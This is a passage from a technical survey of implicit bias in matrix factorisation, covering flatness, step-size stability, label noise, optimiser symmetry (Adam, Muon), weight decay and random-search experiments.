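For deeper products there is no known general formula for the smallest trace, but Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, found close bounds. If A has the restricted isometry constant δ at order 1, the smallest trace among all factorisations of X into L wide enough factors lies within a factor of 1 ± δ of

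L (d1 d2)^{1/L} ‖X‖_nuc^{2 − 2/L}.

The exponent changes with depth, but this quantity always increases with the nuclear norm. The flattest solution therefore has a nuclear norm at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times the smallest possible, at any depth.

In the proof, P_j denotes the product of the factors to the left of W_j, and Q_j the product of those to its right, with an identity matrix where there are none. By restricted isometry, W_j contributes about ‖P_j‖_F² ‖Q_j‖_F² to the trace. The sum of these L terms is at least L times their geometric mean. The norms in the product of the terms can be regrouped according to the L − 1 places where the product of factors can be cut in two. At each cut, the squared norms of the two parts multiply to at least ‖X‖_nuc², because the matrix product of the parts is X. The two identity matrices at the ends contribute d1 d2, which gives the formula. A suitable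 choice of factors makes all these inequalities equalities.

Because this only approximates the trace, Gatmiry and colleagues do not get exact recovery. If δ is the constant at order 2, they bound the squared Frobenius error by

8δ ‖M‖_nuc² / (1 − δ)².

For Gaussian measurements, they improve this bound to order (d1 + d2)‖M‖_nuc²/m, up to logarithmic factors. Because ‖M‖_nuc² is at most r*‖M‖_F², the relative error is small once m is well above r*(d1 + d2).

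Without restricted isometry, depth can remove the preference for low rank. Suppose the only measurement is the trace of a symmetric positive semidefinite matrix. The smallest Hessian trace among its depth-L factorisations is then L times the sum of σ_i^{2 − 2/L} over its singular values. For 3 by 3 matrices with trace 3 and L = 3, this sum is 3 for the identity but 4.33 for a rank-1 matrix, so the full-rank solution is flatter.

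The same exponent appears if every factor is diagonal, even under restricted isometry. For diagonal factors, Ding and colleagues found that flat solutions recover sparse vectors exactly when L = 2, but that the error grew considerably as they increased L to 10. With full matrices, the curvature also includes contributions from the off-diagonal entries, even those that are zero, which restores the nuclear norm. In contrast, when gradient descent starts from a small initialisation, greater depth strengthens its bias towards low rank.

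Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the factors, changes the question. In March 2026 Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, studied the fully observed loss

‖M − W_L ⋯ W_1‖_F² + (λ/L) Σ_j ‖W_j‖_F².

For a given product X, the smallest possible penalty on the factors is λ Σ_i σ_i(X)^{2/L}. At depth L = 2 this is λ times the nuclear norm, and as L grows the sum approaches the rank of X. For almost every M, all global minimisers have the same product, their factors are balanced, and each factor has the same Frobenius norm in every minimiser.

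If M is a single number, the Hessian has the same eigenvalues at every minimiser, so flatness cannot distinguish between them. For larger matrices, Kamber and Parhi prove a lower bound on the trace but leave open whether any minimiser attains it. If the penalty is too large, the product is zero. With L = 3 and λ = 4, for example, this happens when M is a single number below about 2.48. Just above that value, the product jumps to about 1.24.

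### Which solutions a given step size allows

All these results describe the flattest solutions, but gradient descent does not compute a Hessian. Its step size nevertheless limits how sharp a solution it can reach. Let w be the list of all parameters, w* a solution and H the Hessian there. Near w* the gradient is approximately H(w − w*), so a step of size η gives

w − w* ← (I − ηH)(w − w*).

Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the distance by 1 − ηλ. If λ is above 2/η, this number is below −1, and the distance grows while changing sign at every step. Gradient descent can therefore settle only at solutions with

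λ_max ≤ 2/η,

apart from exceptional starts of probability zero.

Kamber and Parhi tested this limit on a random 10 by 20 matrix with three factors. They started gradient descent within 10⁻¹² of a solution, displaced along the top eigenvector. It converged with steps up to 2/λ_max. With larger steps it moved away and the loss rose sharply, but it then settled at another solution unless the step was very large.

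In the running example, the largest Hessian eigenvalue is at least 6.70 at every factorisation of the rank-1 completion, x = 4. With a step size above 2/6.70, about 0.30, gradient descent cannot settle at this completion, but other completions can still be stable. Large steps can therefore prevent gradient descent from finding the low-rank solution.

For a fully observed M, the limit becomes ‖U‖_op² + ‖V‖_op² ≤ 2/η, so larger steps force the factors' operator norms closer together. The simplest case is factoring the number 1 as ab, where the most unbalanced solution allowed is (4.47, 0.22) at a step size of 0.1 and (1.26, 0.79) at 0.9.

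Gan (2026), in *Global Stability and Loss Convergence in Matrix Factorization*, gives a one-line identity that explains how the factors become balanced. If g = ab − 1 is the current error, one step changes a to a − ηgb and b to b − ηga, and so

a² − b² becomes (1 − η²g²)(a² − b²).

Gradient flow has no term in η², which is why it preserves the imbalance. Small steps reduce it only slightly before the error vanishes. With large steps, the error keeps returning near a solution that is too sharp, and each return reduces the imbalance further. Starting from (2.5, 0.41):

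| | η = 0.01 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest stable a² + b² | 200 | 4 |
| Behaviour | Converges directly | Oscillates until step 7, with the loss rising from 0.0003 to 2.1 |
| Endpoint | About (2.50, 0.40) | About (−1.00, −1.00) |

No solution is stable when the step size η exceeds 1. Moon (2026), in *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization*, proves that for η between 1 and √5 − 1, gradient descent from almost every start in an explicit region ends up alternating between two balanced points. At η = 1.05, the product of the factors is about 0.76 at one point and 1.19 at the other. It converges to a solution when η is below 1, though not necessarily a balanced one. Moon extends both results to fully observed rank-1 matrices.

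For larger factors the identity no longer holds, and a step can increase the imbalance, measured by the nuclear norm of U^T U − V^T V. In November 2026 Gan added a correction term that makes a related quantity decrease at every step. As a result, for a class of convex losses with bounded gradients, any step size η below a fixed threshold keeps the factors bounded and makes the loss converge from every starting point. This holds even if the path crosses regions where the sharpness exceeds 2/η. The class includes the cross-entropy loss used for classification but not the squared loss, whose gradient is unbounded.

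Once λ_max is below 2/η, the stability limit has no further effect. Gradient descent can stop at any solution that satisfies the limit, so the limit does not make it minimise sharpness.

### Label noise and sharpness-aware training

Other methods reduce sharpness even with small steps. One is label noise, which adds fresh random noise to the observed numbers b_i at every step of stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent using only a few measurements at a time). In the scalar problem, noise of variance s² keeps the squared error g² at about s² on average even when ab is close to 1, so by Gan's identity a² − b² shrinks by a fraction of about η²s² per step. With η = 0.01 and s = 1, halving this imbalance takes about 7,000 steps, much longer than fitting the data.

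Gatmiry and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem by Zhiyuan Li, Tianhao Wang and Sanjeev Arora that covers the general case. After the loss has reached zero, and in the limit of small steps, label noise moves the parameters along the set of solutions in the direction that reduces the trace of the Hessian fastest. This movement does not by itself guarantee that the parameters reach the smallest trace.

Gatmiry and colleagues tested products of 2, 3, 5 and 10 factors on 600 Gaussian measurements of a 60 by 60 matrix of rank 3, with added noise of variance 1. The trace and the nuclear norm fell together, and the nuclear norm reached the minimum they had computed by convex optimisation. The error on new measurements also fell sharply. Without the added noise, stochastic gradient descent found solutions with much larger errors.

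*Shape Matters* (2020) proves that label noise can lead gradient descent to the true solution even from a large initialisation, when that solution is a sparse vector whose entries are squares of parameters. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction did not produce a strong enough preference for the true solution. Label noise acts more strongly on parameters that the measurements are more sensitive to, so its effect depends on the curvature.

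Another option is to perturb the factors before computing the gradient. To second order, noise of variance ν² in every entry raises the average loss by ½ν² times the trace of the Hessian, so gradient descent on the average loss also lowers the trace. *Noise Regularizes Over-parameterized Rank One Matrix Recovery, Provably* (2022) gives a recovery guarantee for this method when the true matrix has rank 1, and leaves higher ranks to future work.

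Sharpness-aware minimisation replaces the loss with its largest value within a small distance ρ of the current parameters. At a zero-loss solution, this value is about ½ρ²λ_max for the whole loss, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. If one instead maximises each measurement's loss separately and adds the results, the total is ½ρ² times the trace of the Hessian. The number of measurements per step therefore affects which kind of sharpness the method reduces.

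*Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves that, for a class of two-layer networks and in the limit of small steps, both label noise and the version with one example at a time converge globally and exponentially fast to a solution with the smallest trace. The network's features then have effectively rank one. For two matrix factors, *Unpacking the Implicit Norm Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Tensorized Models* (2025) notes that researchers track the effect of sharpness-aware training through the difference between the factors' squared Frobenius norms, which shows how the scale is divided between the factors but not what their product is.

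### Small steps from a small start do not seek flatness

Gradient flow has no stability limit and no noise, so neither mechanism applies to it. From a small initialisation, it keeps the factors nearly balanced. In the fully observed problem, it ends near the flattest factorisation of M only because balanced factors are the flattest ones there. With missing entries, gradient flow does not select its product for flatness.

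In the running example the flow approaches x = 4, where the trace is 12. The minimum trace is 11.31, at x = 2. The difference grows with R. For R = 100 the flow approaches x = 10,000, where the trace is 20,004, while the flattest solution has x = 2 and a trace of about 566. Gradient descent can settle at the flow's endpoint only if its step size is at most about 0.0002.

The flattest solution and the smallest-norm solution also differ in a problem with a single measurement. The problem is to fit w_1² + 2w_2² = 1, with half the squared error as the loss. From a small start with equal entries, gradient flow approaches w_1² = 0 and w_2² = 0.5, the solution with the smallest sum of squares. At any solution, the Hessian has one nonzero eigenvalue, 4w_1² + 16w_2², which is therefore both its trace and its largest eigenvalue. It equals 8 at the flow's endpoint and 4 at the flattest solution, w_1²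 = 1 and w_2² = 0. With a step size above 0.25, gradient descent must settle at a flatter solution than the flow's endpoint, and therefore one with a larger norm.

Matveev and colleagues prove the general version of this example for one measurement with positive coefficients. The solution with the smallest norm uses only the parameters with the largest coefficient, while the solution with the smallest sharpness uses only those with the smallest coefficient. They also observed this trade-off in neural networks for image classification. When the step size η was below about 2/s, where s is the largest sharpness along the gradient flow path, the norm and sharpness of the final network hardly changed with η. Above that value, the sharpness fell roughly like 2/η and the norm increased overall. The networks trained with small steps never had the lowest test error, and in some settings an intermediate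 step size was best.

With enough Gaussian measurements, the true matrix M has the lowest rank, the smallest nuclear norm and the smallest trace of the Hessian, so recovering it does not show that gradient descent was guided by flatness. Matveev and colleagues suggest that flat solutions may generalise well in such problems only because they lie close to solutions of small norm.

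## What other optimisers and random search select

Gradient descent is often biased toward low rank when run on the factors, but has no such bias when run on the entries of X. The bias therefore depends on the factored form. To test whether it also depends on gradient descent, one can keep the factors and fit them with a different method.

### Rotating both factors

For any orthogonal r by r matrix Q, the pairs (U, V) and (UQ, VQ) have the same product and therefore the same loss. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, asks which optimisers reach the same final product whether they start from (U, V) or (UQ, VQ).

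Gradient descent started from the rotated pair (UQ, VQ) stays a rotated copy of the run started from (U, V), so the products of the two runs agree at every step. The gradient with respect to U is GV, where G is the gradient with respect to the product UVᵀ. At the rotated pair it becomes GVQ, so the next step gives (U − ηGV)Q, which is the original step rotated. Momentum has the same property because it adds up past gradients with fixed weights. Muon, a recent optimiser for neural networks, takes such a sum and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1. Rotating the sum changes only its singular vectors on one side, so Muon's step rotates as well. Singh calls such methods equivariant.

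Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, keeps a running average of the squared gradient in each coordinate and divides that coordinate's step by the square root of the average. Because Adam scales each coordinate separately, rotating the factors before a step can give a different result from rotating them after it. For example, with single-row factors u = v = (1, 0) and the loss ½(uv^T)², the gradient for each factor is (1, 0). Adam's first step divides each nonzero coordinate by its own size, which leaves (1, 0), so with a step size of 0.1 both factors move to (0.9, 0) and their product is 0.81. If both factors are first rotated by 45 degrees to (0.707, 0.707), the gradient is also (0.707, 0.707), but Adam's division turns it into (1, 1), a longer step. Both factors then move to (0.607, 0.607), and their product is 0.74. Gradient descent with the same step size gives 0.81 from both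 starts.

Adam is unaffected if Q only reorders coordinates or flips their signs. RMSProp (similar to Adam without momentum) and Lion (which uses only the signs of averaged gradients) are affected by general rotations for the same reason as Adam.

Singh also describes every equivariant rule that depends only on the current gradient. If Γ is the gradient of one factor, the update must have the form K(ΓΓ^T)Γ, where K can be any matrix-valued function. All such rules are equivariant, because ΓΓ^T stays the same when Γ becomes ΓQ. Conversely, two gradients with the same ΓΓ^T differ only by a rotation, so the update for one determines the update for the other. The simplest of these rules keep the singular vectors of Γ and replace each singular value σ with h(σ). For gradient descent h(σ) = ησ, and for an idealised Muon without momentum h(σ) = η.

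### Nine optimisers on one sensing problem

Singh compared nine optimisers on a 40 by 40 matrix of rank 3. Such a matrix has 231 degrees of freedom, and the experiment used 462 Gaussian measurements, twice that number. The factors had 40 columns and started from random entries with a standard deviation of 0.001. The loss had no penalty term, and each optimiser ran from the same three random seeds until the mean squared error on the measurements fell below 10⁻⁷.

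The table gives the average relative error ‖X − M‖_F/‖M‖_F at each optimiser's best step size. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, scaled to sum to 1, so a matrix with exactly k nonzero singular values, all equal, has effective rank k.

| Optimiser | Equivariant | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.000 | 2.95 |
| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.131 | 4.51 |
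| Scalar-Adam | Yes | 0.201 | 5.43 |
| Shampoo | Yes | 0.286 | 6.95 |
| Lion | No | 0.425 | 10.58 |
| Signum | No | 0.445 | 7.83 |
| RMSProp | No | 0.527 | 12.80 |
| Adafactor | No | 0.543 | 10.72 |
| Adam | No | 0.573 | 14.37 |

Scalar-Adam divides every coordinate by one average shared across both factors. Shampoo multiplies the gradient on each side by a matrix computed from all earlier gradients. Signum follows the signs of an averaged gradient, and Adafactor estimates the size of each coordinate from row and column totals.

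All nine fit the data, so their errors differ because they selected different solutions. The two groups do not overlap, but the gap is small, with an error of 0.313 for the worst equivariant run and 0.337 for the best of the others. Choosing the step size by recovery error also requires knowing M. With the step size that fits the data in the fewest steps, Muon's error is 0.91, which puts it in the wrong group. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 over step sizes that differed by a factor of 100, so poor tuning does not explain its result.

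To isolate the cause, Singh interpolated between Adam and scalar-Adam. If v is the average squared gradient of one coordinate and s is the root-mean-square gradient over all coordinates, the modified method divides by

(√v)^p s^{1−p}.

The optimiser is Adam at p = 1 and scalar-Adam at p = 0, with momentum and everything else unchanged. Over five settings from p = 1 down to p = 0, each with its best step size, the error fell from 0.570 to 0.459, 0.348, 0.260 and 0.201. The error was also lower at p = 0 than at p = 1 for every fixed step size except the largest.

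Dividing the whole gradient by a single number a(t) preserves the low-rank preference because it changes only the speed of gradient flow. The flow becomes dU/dt = −GV/a(t), with the same divisor for V. It follows the same path and has the same endpoint, unless it slows down so much that it never gets there. Using separate divisors for separate coordinates changes the path.

Adam's path does not approach that of gradient descent even with tiny steps. Singh tested this on four hyperspectral images, which record a hundred or more wavelengths at every pixel. Singh arranged each image as a matrix with a row per pixel and a column per wavelength, then hid most of the entries. At a step size of 10⁻⁶ and equal training loss, scalar-Adam's matrix was within 0.06% of gradient descent's, while Adam's was 5 to 18% away. But Adam's matrix was not always worse. With each method at its best step size, Adam's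 error on the hidden entries was 11% lower in one case, and on one of the images its solutions had a lower effective rank than those of gradient descent.

### Exceptions in both directions

Singh repeated the sensing test with ten seeds at five sizes from 64 to 256. Gradient descent, scalar-Adam and Muon had lower average errors than Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor at every size. The remaining two optimisers did not fit this pattern.

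Signum, which is not equivariant, recovered M almost exactly at all five sizes when it ran for 40,000 steps with a gradually shrinking step size. At size 40, lengthening the schedule from 20,000 steps to 40,000 and 60,000 reduced its average error from 0.445 to 0.054 and then to nearly zero. Recovery required a matrix of exactly low rank and a large initial step size. With a third of that step size, the error stayed above 0.65 however long the schedule was.

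Shampoo, which is equivariant, did worse than Adam at four of the five sizes. Its update uses inverse roots of matrices, and Singh set the constant added to those matrices for stability to 1 without tuning it.

The clearest exception is Singh's variant of scaled gradient descent, a method Singh credits to a 2021 paper by Tong, Ma and Chi. The variant multiplies the gradient for U by (V^T V + cI)^{-1} and the gradient for V by (U^T U + cI)^{-1}, where c is a positive constant. These matrices rotate with the factors, so the method is equivariant, but its best typical error on the 40 by 40 problem was 0.61, worse than Adam's.

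One can see why by letting c and the step size go to zero. The product then moves according to

dX/dt = −G V(V^T V)^{-1}V^T − U(U^T U)^{-1}U^T G.

The two matrices multiplying G are projections onto the column spaces of V and U. At full width, both column spaces are the whole space, so both projections are the identity and dX/dt = −2G, which is gradient flow on X itself. Starting from zero, this flow would find the part of M that lies in the span of the measurement matrices. With 462 random measurements of a matrix with 1,600 entries, the relative error would be about √(1 − 462/1600) = 0.84. As Singh reduced c to 0.001, the error rose to between 0.85 and 0.88 at most step sizes.

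### Why symmetry alone does not decide the outcome

Because of the symmetry, rotating the starting point does not change the product, but the symmetry does not determine which product the method finds. Gradient descent tends towards low rank because large singular values grow faster than small ones. An equivariant method can remove this difference in growth rate, as the last example shows.

On 12 sensing problems, Singh ran Adam from an ordinary random start and from four rotated copies of it. Rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its Frobenius norm, but the average recovery error changed only from 0.544 to 0.537. This is expected because Gaussian starts favour no direction, so no basis can be better on average. Adam's dependence on the basis therefore does not by itself explain why it recovers M poorly. A more direct cause is that Adam takes nearly the same step in coordinates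 with small gradients as in those with large ones, which reduces the head start of the large singular values.

Singh also tried a version of Adam with one divisor per row of each factor, which is equivariant but still gives different rows different step sizes. Its error was 0.461, about 30% of the way from Adam's to scalar-Adam's, and Singh attributes this share of the gap to the broken symmetry. But sharing a divisor along each row also equalises the steps within the row and so changes the growth of weak directions.

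Muon recovered M better than gradient descent in the experiment, with an error below 10⁻⁵, but its success is harder to explain. Suppose every entry of a matrix with eigenvalues 3 and 1 is observed. Under an idealised Muon, each factor's entry along an eigenvector grows by η per step, whatever its size, so both eigenvalues of the product reach 1 at the same moment. The smaller one then stops while the larger one continues to 3, so there is no rank-1 phase, however small the initialisation.

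Muon recovered M only when the steps were large. It succeeded with initial step sizes of 0.03 and 0.1, which shrank during the run, but the error was 0.75 with 0.01 and 0.91 with 0.003. Raising the starting size from 0.001 to 0.01 made no difference to Muon, but increased the error of gradient descent from 0.13 to 0.32. Singh leaves open how to calculate the rank of the solution from the function h.

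Muon does not seem to minimise the nuclear norm either. On one of the three problems, a convex solver found a matrix that fitted the data with a nuclear norm of 38.42, slightly below the 38.51 of M, but Muon still returned M. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) likewise distinguishes Muon's bias from nuclear-norm minimisation, in a local analysis that assumes a fixed rank. Near-exact recovery does not require balanced factors, since Muon's factors ended far less balanced than those of gradient descent, with ‖U^T U − V^T V‖_F at 1.65 compared with 0.06.

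Muon loses its advantage when M is only approximately low-rank. Singh added a component perpendicular to the rank-3 part and increased its share of the squared Frobenius norm. Once that share exceeded about 4%, gradient descent had a lower error than Muon.

### Spectral steps without factors

Spectral gradient descent applies an idealised Muon step directly to a matrix, without factors, so it can show whether equalising the singular values favours low rank by itself. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) analyses it for a linear classifier that assigns a matrix input X_i to one of two classes by the sign of ⟨W, X_i⟩. Each input is the sum of a common rank-r signal matrix, whose sign depends on the class, and a rank-1 matrix specific to that example. Some training labels are wrong, and the classifier can fit them only by using the example-specific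 parts.

During training, W grows without bound, but its direction converges. Under the conditions of the theorem, the rank of the limiting direction depends on the row and column directions of the example-specific matrices. If these are random, a weighted sum of n of the matrices has rank n, and the spectral step sets all n singular values to 1, so the limiting direction has rank r + n. If the matrices all share one row direction, their sum has rank 1 and the limiting direction has rank r + 1. With 100 examples and a signal of rank 1, the rank is 101 in the first case and 2 in the second.

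The spectral step therefore has no general preference for low rank in an unfactored model. Lower rank also did not always come with better generalisation than gradient descent, because which method generalised better depended on both the strength and the arrangement of the example-specific parts. This setting differs too much from matrix sensing to explain Muon's results there, but it suggests that the factorisation matters for Muon too.

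### Weight decay and one-way jumps in rank

When the product has more than two factors and training uses weight decay, the noise in stochastic gradient descent can also lead to low rank. Dai, Karzand and Srebro showed in 2021 that penalising the squared size of L factors amounts to penalising Σ σ_i^{2/L} over the singular values of the product. For L > 2 this penalty is not convex, and the penalised loss can have local minima of different ranks. Wang and Jacot (2024) proved in *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs* that the noise can move training from a higher rank to a lower one but not back.

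A single number shows why the way back is closed. Let x = w^L, let the penalty be λw² for each of the L factors, and suppose that the data pull x upwards with strength g. Then

dw/dt = g w^{L−1} − 2λw.

The right-hand side is negative when w^{L−2} < 2λ/g. For L > 2, a small enough w therefore shrinks to zero under any bounded pull. With L = 3, λ = 0.1 and g = 1, this happens whenever w is below 0.2. With L = 2, w cancels from the inequality, and w can grow again from any positive value if g exceeds 2λ. For deeper products, the inequality also means that training from a very small start can collapse to zero with weight decay, although such a start favours low rank without it.

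To explain how the rank falls, Wang and Jacot consider stochastic gradient descent that picks one observed entry at random at each step. If every entry it picks for a long time lies in the same k columns, weight decay shrinks the other columns of the product almost to zero, which leaves a matrix of approximate rank k or less. Such a run of picks has positive probability, so one eventually occurs. They prove that, for small enough steps, training reaches the set of nearly balanced, bounded factors of approximate rank at most k with probability one, and then never leaves it.

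The waiting time in this argument can be very long, because the run of lucky picks has to last about 1/(λη) steps, up to logarithmic factors. For a 2 by 2 matrix with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, this is 50 steps, and the chance of staying in one column for that long is about 10⁻¹⁵. The jumps came much sooner in experiments, so other sequences of picks must also cause them. The proof also needs a far smaller step size than the experiments used, and it assumes independent picks, whereas in practice people usually shuffle the data and go through all of it in each round.

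The experiments used a 2 by 2 matrix with 1s on the diagonal, a small number ε in one corner and the other corner missing. Apart from scaling and the order of the rows, this is the running example [1 R; R x] with R = 1/ε. For ε = 0.25 and three factors, stochastic gradient descent with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2 jumped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. Such strong weight decay prevents a good fit, so Wang and Jacot started new runs from various points along this one, with much smaller λ and η. The new runs ended at rank 2 if they started before the jump, and filled in the missing entry correctly if they started after it. For ε = 0.1, none of five runs with three factors jumped within 5,000 steps, while all five with four factors did.

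If training continues with the same noise, the jumps continue past the correct rank and the solution eventually reaches approximate rank 1, so one has to stop training or reduce the noise in time. This noise comes only from the choice of entries and persists because weight decay prevents an exact fit. It differs from the label noise discussed earlier, which favours a small trace of the Hessian.

### Drawing factors at random until they fit

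Random search drops optimisation altogether. It draws all the factors from a fixed probability distribution, checks whether their product fits the data, and repeats until it does. The volume hypothesis states that random search would generalise well for neural networks because, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that don't. Gradient descent would then succeed simply by landing in the larger region. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) tested this hypothesis in matrix factorisation in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* and found opposite results for wide and deep products.

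Their theorem on width covers products of any fixed depth L. It allows an antisymmetric activation function between the factors, such as tanh or the identity, under mild smoothness and growth conditions. The factors' entries are drawn independently from a symmetric distribution that has finite moments and gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of zero. Dividing the entries by the square root of the number of columns keeps the product at a stable size. As the width grows, the probability of a small error in the unmeasured directions among draws that fit the data approaches the probability among all draws. With Gaussian entries, the difference is of order 1/√r, where r is the width.

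For two factors, each entry of UV^T is a sum of r independent terms, so by the central limit theorem the product approaches a matrix of independent Gaussian entries as r grows. The inner products of such a matrix with perpendicular matrices are independent, so the measurements give no information about its components perpendicular to the measurement matrices. In deeper products, the antisymmetric activation keeps the entries uncorrelated.

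In the running example, [1 2; 2 x], random search over a very wide factorisation would draw x from a Gaussian with mean zero, whatever the other three entries are. If the entries have variance 1 before scaling, the standard deviation of x is about 0.7, so the rank-1 value x = 4 almost never comes up. For general measurements, the average of the solutions that random search returns is the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, which gradient descent on X also finds when it starts from zero.

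Soltanolkotabi and colleagues proved that gradient descent on two factors recovers M from a small random start at any width if the measurements satisfy restricted isometry, so it does not deteriorate in this way. Alexander and colleagues therefore have a proven case in which random search does worse than gradient descent. Their theorem fixes the tolerance for fitting the data before the width grows, so it does not rule out that random search would give good results with a sufficiently strict tolerance at each width.

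The theorem on depth has stronger assumptions. There is no activation function, M has rank 1 and Frobenius norm 1, and the measurements satisfy restricted isometry at order 2 with some constant below 1. The factors have Gaussian entries and are rescaled after each draw so that their product also has norm 1. If a draw fits the data to within a tolerance, its error in the unmeasured directions is at most a constant times that tolerance, except with probability of order 1/L.

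This happens because a product of many random matrices is nearly rank 1. Each extra factor stretches some directions more than others, and the differences accumulate, so the ratio of the second singular value to the first shrinks exponentially with depth. In the long run, each tenfold reduction in this ratio takes about 16 factors for 5 by 5 Gaussian matrices and about 450 for 100 by 100 matrices. The product is therefore nearly rank 1 only when the depth is large compared with the width. If such a product fits the measurements of M, its difference from M is approximately rank 2, and restricted isometry then implies that the difference is small.

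So the random draws are biased towards rank 1 before any data are used. This bias would be a disadvantage if M had rank 2, because very deep products would hardly ever come close to M. Rescaling every product to norm 1 also uses the norm of M, which is normally unknown.

Alexander and colleagues tested both effects on 5 by 5 matrices of rank 1 with 15 measurements, using eight trials for each setting. With two factors, the error of random search rose with width until the method did no better than ignoring the data. With factors of width 5, its error fell as the depth increased to 10 and approached the error of gradient descent. The same happened with tanh and with leaky ReLU, which the theory doesn't cover. Gradient descent had low errors throughout for the identity and tanh, and somewhat higher errors for leaky ReLU.

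Experiments on neural networks have also disagreed about the volume hypothesis. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, point out that the conflicting studies used training sets of very different sizes. In networks with binary weights, they found that the advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows. In matrix sensing, this advantage must disappear once the measurements determine X completely, because every method that fits them exactly then returns M.
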